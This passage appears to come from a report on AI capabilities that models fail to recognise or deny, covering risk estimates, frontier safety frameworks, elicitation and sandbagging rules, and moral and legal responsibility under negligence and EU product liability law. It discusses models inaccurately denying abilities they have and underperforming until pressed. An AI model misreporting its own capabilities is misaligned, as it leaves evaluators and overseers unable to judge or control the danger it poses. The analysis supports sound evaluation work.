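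Suppose the capability works 80% of the time, and users make an average of 0.10 harmful attempts per deployment of the model each year, or one for every ten deployments. The model also makes 0.05 attempts on its own initiative if it recognises the capability, and 0.001 if it doesn't. The expected number of successful attempts per deployment each year is then 0.8 × (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.12 if the model recognises the capability, and 0.8 × (0.10 + 0.001), or about 0.081, if it doesn't. The danger is therefore about a third lower when the model doesn't recognise the capability.

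When the model has no outside users, for example because a company runs it only internally on long research tasks, the total is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 with recognition and 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008 without it. The total is therefore 50 times as high with recognition. How much recognition matters depends mainly on who can use the model.

| Invented case | Capability recognised | Capability not recognised |
|---|---|---|
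| Users and the model both make attempts | 0.12 | 0.081 |
| No users | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| No users, 10% chance that the model recognises the capability on the first day | 0.04 | 0.0047 |
| Users, and self-doubt halves the success rate | 0.12 | 0.040 |
| Users, and recognition makes the model refuse more of them | 0.07 | 0.081 |

The very low figure of 0.0008 depends heavily on the model not recognising its ability. If there is a 10% chance that the model recognises it on the first day, the average number of attempts is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, and the total rises to about 0.0047, nearly six times as high. A developer who relied on the model's ignorance would need to be very confident that it would last.

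A model that doesn't recognise its capability may also succeed less often, because it may give up early or answer vaguely. If this halved the success rate to 0.4, the total with users would fall from 0.081 to about 0.040. But a determined user can press the model for a better answer, so evaluators shouldn't assume that the rate would stay that low with such a user.

Recognising a capability could also make a model less dangerous. A model that recognises it can find a street from a picture has more reason to be careful when somebody asks it to trace a stranger. Suppose recognition leads it to refuse so often that users succeed only 30% of the time, while its own attempts still succeed 80% of the time. The total with recognition is then 0.10 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.07, which is less than the 0.081 for the model that doesn't recognise its ability, so telling the model about it would make it safer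 overall. It isn't clear that real models would behave like this, since in Scale AI's chemistry test they usually answered questions even after classing them as risky.

The sum leaves out accidents such as the album captions. These may be more common when a capability is unrecognised, because a model that doesn't recognise its ability to identify a street has no reason to check whether it has just done so. The sum also leaves out what people could do without the model. If 20% of the users' attempts would have succeeded anyway, the model adds 0.10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.06 successes through users, not 0.08. Finally, it counts all harms equally, although a capability that could kill thousands of people deserves attention at a far lower rate than one that reveals an address.

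### Skills that a model uses but cannot report

The photograph model can display an ability that it leaves out of its plans, but a model could also use a skill in its plans that it can't display or describe. People have many such skills. Cyclists steer slightly into a fall to stay upright, but few can say that they do it, and some would deny it.

Imagine an AI agent whose task is to return a lost camera to its owner. It calls local shops to ask whether anyone recognises a description, and it nearly always calls shops in the right neighbourhood. When an evaluator shows it the pictures from the camera and asks where they were taken, it doesn't name a place, even when told to guess. Fine-tuning it to answer doesn't help. Whatever links the pictures to a place affects which shops it calls but not its answers. This case is hypothetical, though Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a signal inside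 a model that faded before it could affect the reply.

A test that scores answers would find no capability here. The capability would count as unrecognised under the definition used so far, because the model denies having it, yet the model plans with it without difficulty. So a model's denial of an ability is not good evidence that it can't plan with that ability.

The skill would add danger through different routes from the photograph model's. Suppose users who ask for a location succeed 10% of the time, but the agent's own attempts succeed 80% of the time. With the same invented numbers of attempts, users would contribute 0.01 harmful successes and the agent 0.04. An evaluator who considered only users' questions would miss four-fifths of the danger. They would also underestimate the danger from users, because a stalker who couldn't get an address from the agent might still persuade it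 to have a parcel delivered there.

To find an unrecognised skill, evaluators have to score what the model achieves as well as what it says. They could replace the camera's pictures with ones of another city, as in Harding and Sharadin's test, and see whether the agent starts phoning shops there. But someone has to suspect the skill before designing the test.

### What the frameworks require

None of the main frameworks seems to make a capability's status depend on whether the model recognises it. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI bases elicitation on what misusers could manage, which would include telling the photograph model to guess. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the EU code and Californian law. It covers both misuse and models acting by themselves,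 across cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the most explicit about elicitation. The company regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Its rules for measuring capabilities don't mention what the model believes about itself. The closest rule is about sandbagging, and it requires evaluators to overcome the underperformance or else assume a cautious upper bound on the true score. That rule may not cover an honest denial, because it concerns models that perform differently in tests and in real conditions. The photograph model answers "I cannot tell" in both until somebody presses it.

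This version dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was replacing it. OpenAI addresses how a model describes its abilities in a separate document, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the August edition added a section on the model's capabilities and limits. A rule about describing abilities accurately might reduce denials, but it has no role in deciding how dangerous a model is.

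For each threshold, Anthropic's 2026 policy instead sets out the argument a developer ought to be able to make, for example that using the model won't make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them unconditionally if it must do so alone. It also declines to specify in advance which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Neither the thresholds nor the rules for its regular Risk Reports mention the model's self-knowledge.

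An unrecognised capability could be missed in one part of the policy. When the risk of sabotage by a misaligned model is "merely plausible", the policy allows a fairly simple safety case that relies heavily on the model's limitations. A developer might cite the model's own low estimate of its abilities as evidence of those limitations. But the policy later calls for assessments showing that models lack the ability to carry out irreversible sabotage, and a model's denial that it has this ability does not show that it lacks it.

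In its account of the policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Still, evaluators who left out those techniques could easily have missed an ability that the model didn't show by default.

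Google DeepMind's framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some protections before a model reaches these levels, and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, explains that the tracked levels call for a proportionate response when a risk is significant but not yet critical. Neither this change nor the version's other main change, stricter security, concerns self-knowledge. A lower level is useful when evaluators have only partly brought out a capability, because they don't have to choose between full safeguards and none.

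METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, require elicitation in their policies. Such counts go out of date quickly, since Anthropic alone put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026.

### Acting on what OpenAI could not rule out

In August 2026, OpenAI acted on a capability that it hadn't yet established in Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

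Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's assessment of Astra's cyber capabilities was preliminary and not a classification. OpenAI nevertheless restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights, and monitored all its work as an agent for risky actions. It also paused internal uses of Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold for critical cyber capabilities.

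OpenAI was right to take precautions during those 25 days, because the capability turned out to be there. But we can't tell from one case how often "cannot rule out" would be a false alarm. It also doesn't justify counting every capability that evaluators have failed to rule out, which would again make every model count as dangerous. OpenAI had a positive reason for concern, since Astra had performed strongly in its early evaluations and experts shared the worry.

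Anthropic faced a similar doubt in February 2026 but decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, while admitting that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which is part of what crossing the threshold would have required. Both companies took some of the precautions for a capability they hadn't shown their models to have.

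In both cases, the doubt was about whether the model had the capability. The photograph model has already placed 80 pictures, so its ability is not in doubt. If strong but incomplete results justify restricting a model, a demonstrated ability should too, even if the model still denies having it.

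## Who is responsible when the capability was not recognised

Suppose a stalker types "guess anyway", learns a woman's street from the photograph model, and attacks her outside her home. He is to blame for the attack, regardless of what the model outputs about its own abilities. But one company built the model, outside evaluators tested it, and another company put it into an app, all without realising it could do this. Do they share the blame?

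### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), the person must have had enough control over what she did and been aware of enough about it. She can fail to meet the first condition if she was compelled, and the second if she was ignorant.

The encyclopedia gives the example of John, who presses a button on the wall of a gym. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John seems blameworthy only if he realises what he is doing, that it is wrong (or at least that it has the features that make it wrong), that somebody might get hurt, and that he could leave the button alone. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless the mistake was his own fault because he ignored a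 warning sign above it.

Someone can be aware enough to be responsible without strictly knowing. In an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. Dorfman has no good reason to trust the chemist, so he doesn't know the powder is arsenic, but this hardly excuses him. Similarly, a developer that believed correctly, but on flimsy evidence, that its model could locate people couldn't use its lack of proof as an excuse. Alexander Guerrero argues that someone who is unsure whether an act is wrong can be blameworthy for going ahead, even if her uncertainty isn't her fault.

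### Whether blameless ignorance always excuses

Michael Zimmerman and Rosen think ignorance excuses far more people than we usually suppose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs their argument with an example. If John presses a button in a gym, thinking it is a light switch, and injures Mary, he is to blame for her injury only if he is to blame for his mistake. He can't choose his beliefs at will, so he is to blame for the mistake only if he is to blame for something that led to it, such as throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread. He is to blame for that only if he realised at the time that it was wrong. If he didn't, we have to look for an earlier failure.

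The search can end only at something John did while consciously believing that, all things considered, he shouldn't do it. Such acts seem to be rare, so much of our ordinary blame would be mistaken. Harman (2011) explains in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate* that Rosen is even more sceptical, holding that we never know that anyone is blameworthy, because we never know that such an act has taken place.

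A manager at the company that built the photograph model might have asked the model whether it could locate pictures, accepted its "no", and never run the test with 100 photographs. On Zimmerman and Rosen's view, she is excused if the test never occurred to her. She is also excused if she thought of it but persuaded herself that meeting the release date mattered more, because she then didn't believe that skipping the test was wrong all things considered. This second excuse is hard to accept because it lets people off for being good at rationalising.

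One reply is that a belief can count even when the person isn't thinking about it. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food still has the information in her memory. Most people would blame her, even though she wasn't aware of doing anything wrong. The manager may likewise know that models' self-assessments are unreliable, even without having thought about it that week.

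Another reply, from FitzPatrick's *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, is that people can be to blame for their ignorance even if they never knowingly did wrong. It is enough that they could reasonably have been expected to do better and failed through a vice such as laziness, arrogance or lack of curiosity. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are acceptable. Neil Levy objects that Potter doesn't see his arrogance as a vice, so from his own point of view he has no reason to correct it, and we can't reasonably expect him to.

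George Sher and other philosophers defend what Sher calls "responsibility without awareness". They hold that someone can be to blame for an entirely unwitting act if she could and should have known better. This is roughly how people ordinarily think about negligence.

Levy's objection seems much weaker against the manager than against Potter. Potter would have to question his whole moral outlook, whereas the manager already accepts that selling a tool to stalkers would be bad. She only needs to check a fact, and published research on models' self-knowledge gives her a reason to. Even if Levy is right about what we can reasonably expect of people, we can reasonably expect her to check.

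A different manager might know that the model can locate private homes and see nothing wrong with releasing it. The company has then recognised the capability but not why it matters. Zimmerman and Rosen would excuse this manager too if her moral ignorance was blameless. Harman and others think she is to blame if she knew that the release put people in danger, because that is what made it wrong, even if she did not think of it as wrong.

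### Whether a person must have been able to do otherwise

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for actions they couldn't have avoided. In his thought experiment, a man called Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black wants him to do it and will force him if he shows any sign of changing his mind. Jones never wavers, so Black never interferes. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he seems fully responsible, because Black made no difference to what he did. Some critics reply that Jones still had an alternative, since he could at least have begun to waver.

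If Frankfurt is right, responsibility depends on why someone acted, not on whether she had an alternative. Philosophers disagree about whether she must have believed she had one to be blameworthy. Levy holds that she must. Carolina Sartorio argues that she can be blameworthy even if she knew she had none, provided that this belief didn't affect her deliberation.

Dotty sits in an unlocked room that she thinks is locked. A man collapses in the corridor and calls for help, but she stays where she is and he dies. If she would have rushed out had she thought the door was open, her mistake explains why she didn't help and gives her at least a partial excuse. But if she heard him and carried on reading because she didn't care, her belief about the door doesn't explain why she didn't help, and on Sartorio's approach it doesn't protect her from blame. Had the door really been locked, we could still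 blame her for not caring, but hardly for his death.

### Harm done and harm not prevented

An unrecognised ability can lead to harm because somebody uses it or because nobody does. As an example of the first, suppose Ben thinks he is far too weak to move an old garden wall. He pushes it as a joke, and it falls on his neighbour. He meant to push the wall but didn't foresee the result, so whether we blame him depends on whether the wall was visibly leaning.

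The customer who has the photograph model caption a friend's album is in a similar position if he posts the captions and a stalker reads them. He didn't know the model could identify streets, but he could see the street names in the captions before he posted them. His excuse is about as good as Ben's would be if the wall was leaning. The developer never saw the captions, so any fault of its own must lie in what it did before the release.

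In a hypothetical case of the second kind, a hiker breaks his leg and sends his sister a picture of the valley, but no coordinates, before his phone dies. She asks the model where the valley is. It replies "I cannot tell from a picture", although it would have named the valley if she had told it to guess. Rescuers find him a day later than they otherwise would have, and he loses his foot.

The sister did nothing wrong, because she had no reason to doubt the reply. The developer is also less to blame than in the stalking case, since people usually have a weaker duty to prevent harm than to avoid causing it. The hiker may be no worse off than if the model had never existed, unless his sister relied on it instead of sending the picture to someone who knew the mountains.

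A developer that knew the denial was false, and left it in place to discourage stalkers, would be harder to excuse. It would have protected the woman in the photographs by misleading the hiker's sister, leaving the hiker worse off. An open refusal, such as "I don't locate photographs, so please send this to mountain rescue", would have protected the woman just as well without misleading the sister.

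### Whether the model itself can be responsible

Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing AI systems aren't moral agents, although future ones could be, even without consciousness. Semler thinks that present systems lack moral understanding, and that they can't act intentionally because they have no mental states. Semler also distinguishes beings whose acts can be wrong from beings that can be responsible for their acts. A small child who bites another might belong only to the first group. If Semler is right about existing systems, the photograph model's ignorance of its ability isn't an excuse, because only something that we could otherwise blame needs one.

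Others think AI systems could qualify. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. Good behaviour alone doesn't show commitment, and a system might break a norm despite being committed to it, as people do. Fleig-Goldstein proposes testing whether the system changes its method when its limits change, so that it keeps doing as well as those limits allow. For instance, a model committed to protecting home addresses might examine each picture when it had plenty of time, and decline every picture of a house when it didn't. A model that only repeated a trained refusal would fail the test.

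Researchers can apply this test to behaviour without finding beliefs inside the network, which is an advantage. But the test may be too easy to pass. A route planner that switches to a cruder method on a slow phone also adapts to its limits, and nobody would blame it. Fleig-Goldstein could answer that the planner's commitment is very weak, because it would fail under most other changes. The paper leaves open which internal limits excuse a system, but suggests that the answer depends partly on whether those limits can change. A system's false belief about its own abilities would be an obvious case to consider.

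Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, lists self-awareness, which includes knowing facts about oneself, among the conditions for being a person. Ward finds the evidence about current systems inconclusive and knows of no tests of whether they can reflect on and change their own aims. The photograph model's mistaken denial wouldn't settle whether it is a person, because people can also be wrong about themselves, like the singer who thinks she can't reach a high C.

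Even if the model could be responsible, nobody else would be less responsible. Fleig-Goldstein mentions a driver who escapes a speeding fine by pleading incompetence and loses his licence as a result. Excusing a model because it doesn't know what it can do would similarly be a reason to supervise it more closely, and the people who built and deployed it would have to do that.

### Developer, evaluator, deployer and user

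Suppose the stalker used the photograph model through a travel company's holiday app, and an outside evaluator had tested the model before its release. The table shows what each party might have known.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have found out | Cost of finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model denies that it can locate pictures, and such denials are unreliable | It places 80 of 100 when told to guess | An afternoon, or months for a thorough search |
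| Evaluator | How to get past a denial | The same, if it had enough access | Part of its normal work |
| Travel company | Who its customers are and what instructions it gave the model | What its own app does with typical pictures | A day or two |
| Stalker | What he meant to do | Nothing that matters to his guilt | None |

A model's ignorance of its own capability doesn't excuse the developer. The developer is excused only if its own ignorance was blameless, and the model's denial is just one piece of evidence about what it can do. Relying on that denial is like handing someone a gun because the last owner said it wasn't loaded, when checking takes very little time and the consequences of being wrong are serious.

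A proper search that found nothing would excuse the developer. The search would have to use at least the methods that a stalker might try, and be more thorough where the possible harm is greater. After the release, the developer would also need to watch for reports of the ability and act on them quickly. If it did all this, the developer could be blameless even though the model had the ability all along.

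A developer that skips its tests is careless even if they would have missed the capability, though in that case its carelessness didn't cause the harm. Suppose two doctors each give a drug to a patient who has an allergy to it that no test or record would have revealed. One doctor asked about allergies and read the notes, and the other did neither. The second was careless, even though neither could have known about the allergy.

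The evaluator's responsibility depends largely on what it reported. If it asked the model, was told no, and wrote "cannot locate photographs", it misled the developer and shares the blame. If it wrote that it had two days and access only to the finished product, and listed what it tried, the developer knew how little the result meant. An evaluator that could have asked for more access but didn't is less responsible than the first and more responsible than the second.

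The travel company probably can't fine-tune the model or inspect its workings, but it knows things about its app that the developer doesn't. If it instructed the model to suggest a place for every picture, then the company itself removed the denial. It can't excuse itself by citing the developer's assurance that the model couldn't locate photographs.

None of this reduces the stalker's guilt. Several parties can be responsible for the same harm, and blaming one doesn't reduce the blame on the others.

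### Negligence

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a person suing for negligence usually has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Courts compare the defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, so sincere ignorance isn't a defence by itself. The law is therefore closer to Sher's view than to Zimmerman's. This may be partly because a civil court has to decide who pays, which isn't quite the same as deciding who deserves blame.

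Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Some think John must have foreseen that Mary might break her arm, while others think it is enough that he foresaw an injury. Courts generally don't require defendants to foresee the details, so the developer wouldn't have needed to imagine this particular stalker, and researchers had named stalking as a risk of such models by 2025. However, the attack was someone else's deliberate crime, and courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime.

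The American judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known formula for reasonable care in 1947. Under it, a defendant is negligent for not taking a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose the developer should estimate a 17% chance that the model's denial is false, and that a model with the ability has a 5% chance of leading to an injury that costs €200,000. The expected loss is 0.17 × 0.05 × €200,000 = €1,700. Assuming the developer could cheaply prevent the harm once it knew about the ability, it would be negligent not to run a €500 test.

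On those figures, a €50,000 search with extensive fine-tuning would not be worth its cost. But if the loss were €200 million, as it might be for a capability that helped someone make a pathogen, the expected loss would be €1.7 million, and the search would be well worth it. The formula depends on probabilities that nobody knows well, but it shows why a developer might reasonably accept a denial about a trivial skill and not about a dangerous one.

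### Product liability in the European Union

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), victims of defective products have to prove the defect, the damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was at fault. The directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A developer can't escape liability through its contract terms, and a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the developer's liability. Victims can also bring claims under national negligence law.

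In its recitals, which explain its articles, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, even if customers only use the system over the internet. The recitals also state that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. This concerns products that keep learning after release, so it may not apply to an ability that the photograph model had from the start.

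The woman the stalker attacked could claim for her injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm. If he had only learned her address, she would probably have no claim under this law, because an invasion of privacy alone isn't enough. Even after the attack, she might struggle to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. The European Union's recitals include some misuse in that use, such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration, but one recital refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and stalking is a crime. The developer could also argue that a street name is information, which doesn't count as a product. The woman could reply that the software caused the harm by working out the name. It isn't clear which argument a court would accept.

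The hiker's claim looks weaker. Defectiveness depends on safety, not fitness for use, so a chatbot that fails to identify a valley is probably unhelpful but not defective. The result might be different for an app sold to mountain rescuers, because courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm.

Countries are putting these rules into national law at different speeds. Germany published its new law on 27 October 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A week later, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished, apparently overlooking Germany. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published even a draft by 4 December. The United Kingdom still follows the 1985 framework,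 except for Northern Ireland, which has to implement the new rules. Models on the EU market before 9 December 2026 also remain under the old regime, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update could bring them under the new one.

Claimants will often need the developer's own test results. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume that the product is defective if the developer refuses. A&O Shearman notes that German courts can also order third parties to disclose evidence. These could include an outside evaluator. A third party may withhold its trade secrets, and its failure to disclose evidence creates no presumption against the developer. Where a case is technically too difficult to prove in the usual way, the claimant may only have to show that a defect is likely.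 The directive allows this only if the difficulties are "excessive", but Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word.

### Whether unused elicitation methods defeat the developer's defence

Under the development risk defence, a developer can escape liability by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant, because the European Union's recitals set the standard at the most advanced objective knowledge accessible. The model's reports about itself must be even less relevant.

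The defence would therefore fail for the photograph model. Anyone could have typed "guess anyway" before the release, and the developer's failure to try this doesn't show that the ability was scientifically undiscoverable. The same reasoning should apply to stronger published methods, such as fine-tuning on demonstrations. If fine-tuning would have exposed a dangerous ability, a developer that didn't use it would find it hard to prove that the ability was undiscoverable.

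Cost seems to matter less here than in negligence. The article on the defence doesn't mention it, so a developer could reasonably decline a €50,000 search and still be liable because the search would have found the capability. Conversely, a developer that ran no tests at all could use the defence if it proved that no accessible method would have found the capability, like the careless doctor whose patient had an undetectable allergy.

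There must be some limit to what counts as discoverable, because an evaluator could in principle find any ability by typing enough random prompts. If that were sufficient, the defence would never apply to a language model. A sensible court would presumably ask whether a known method had a realistic chance of revealing the defect. The defence might then cover an ability that appeared only after one particular string of nonsense words. According to Eversheds Sutherland, the test concerns the specific product and defect. So general knowledge that models have hidden abilities shouldn't defeat the defence, and a developer shouldn't be able to use the defence just because nobody fully understands how models work.

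The timing is less certain. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, a researcher publishes a prompt in June that brings out a dangerous ability, and someone uses the prompt to cause an injury in September. The EU article refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was under the manufacturer's control, so a developer could argue that only January matters. The recital mentions only the period of control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, so it suggests that June counts too. This is the better reading, because a developer that still runs the model can act on the discovery. The Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) summarises similar reasoning by the German government, which holds that manufacturers with this kind of control can still prevent defects after a product has left them.

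Countries may also restrict or remove the defence for particular kinds of product, if they can show that this is proportionate and in the public interest. Hungary has limited it for medicines. A country that did the same for AI models would make developers pay even for harm from an ability that no known method could have revealed.
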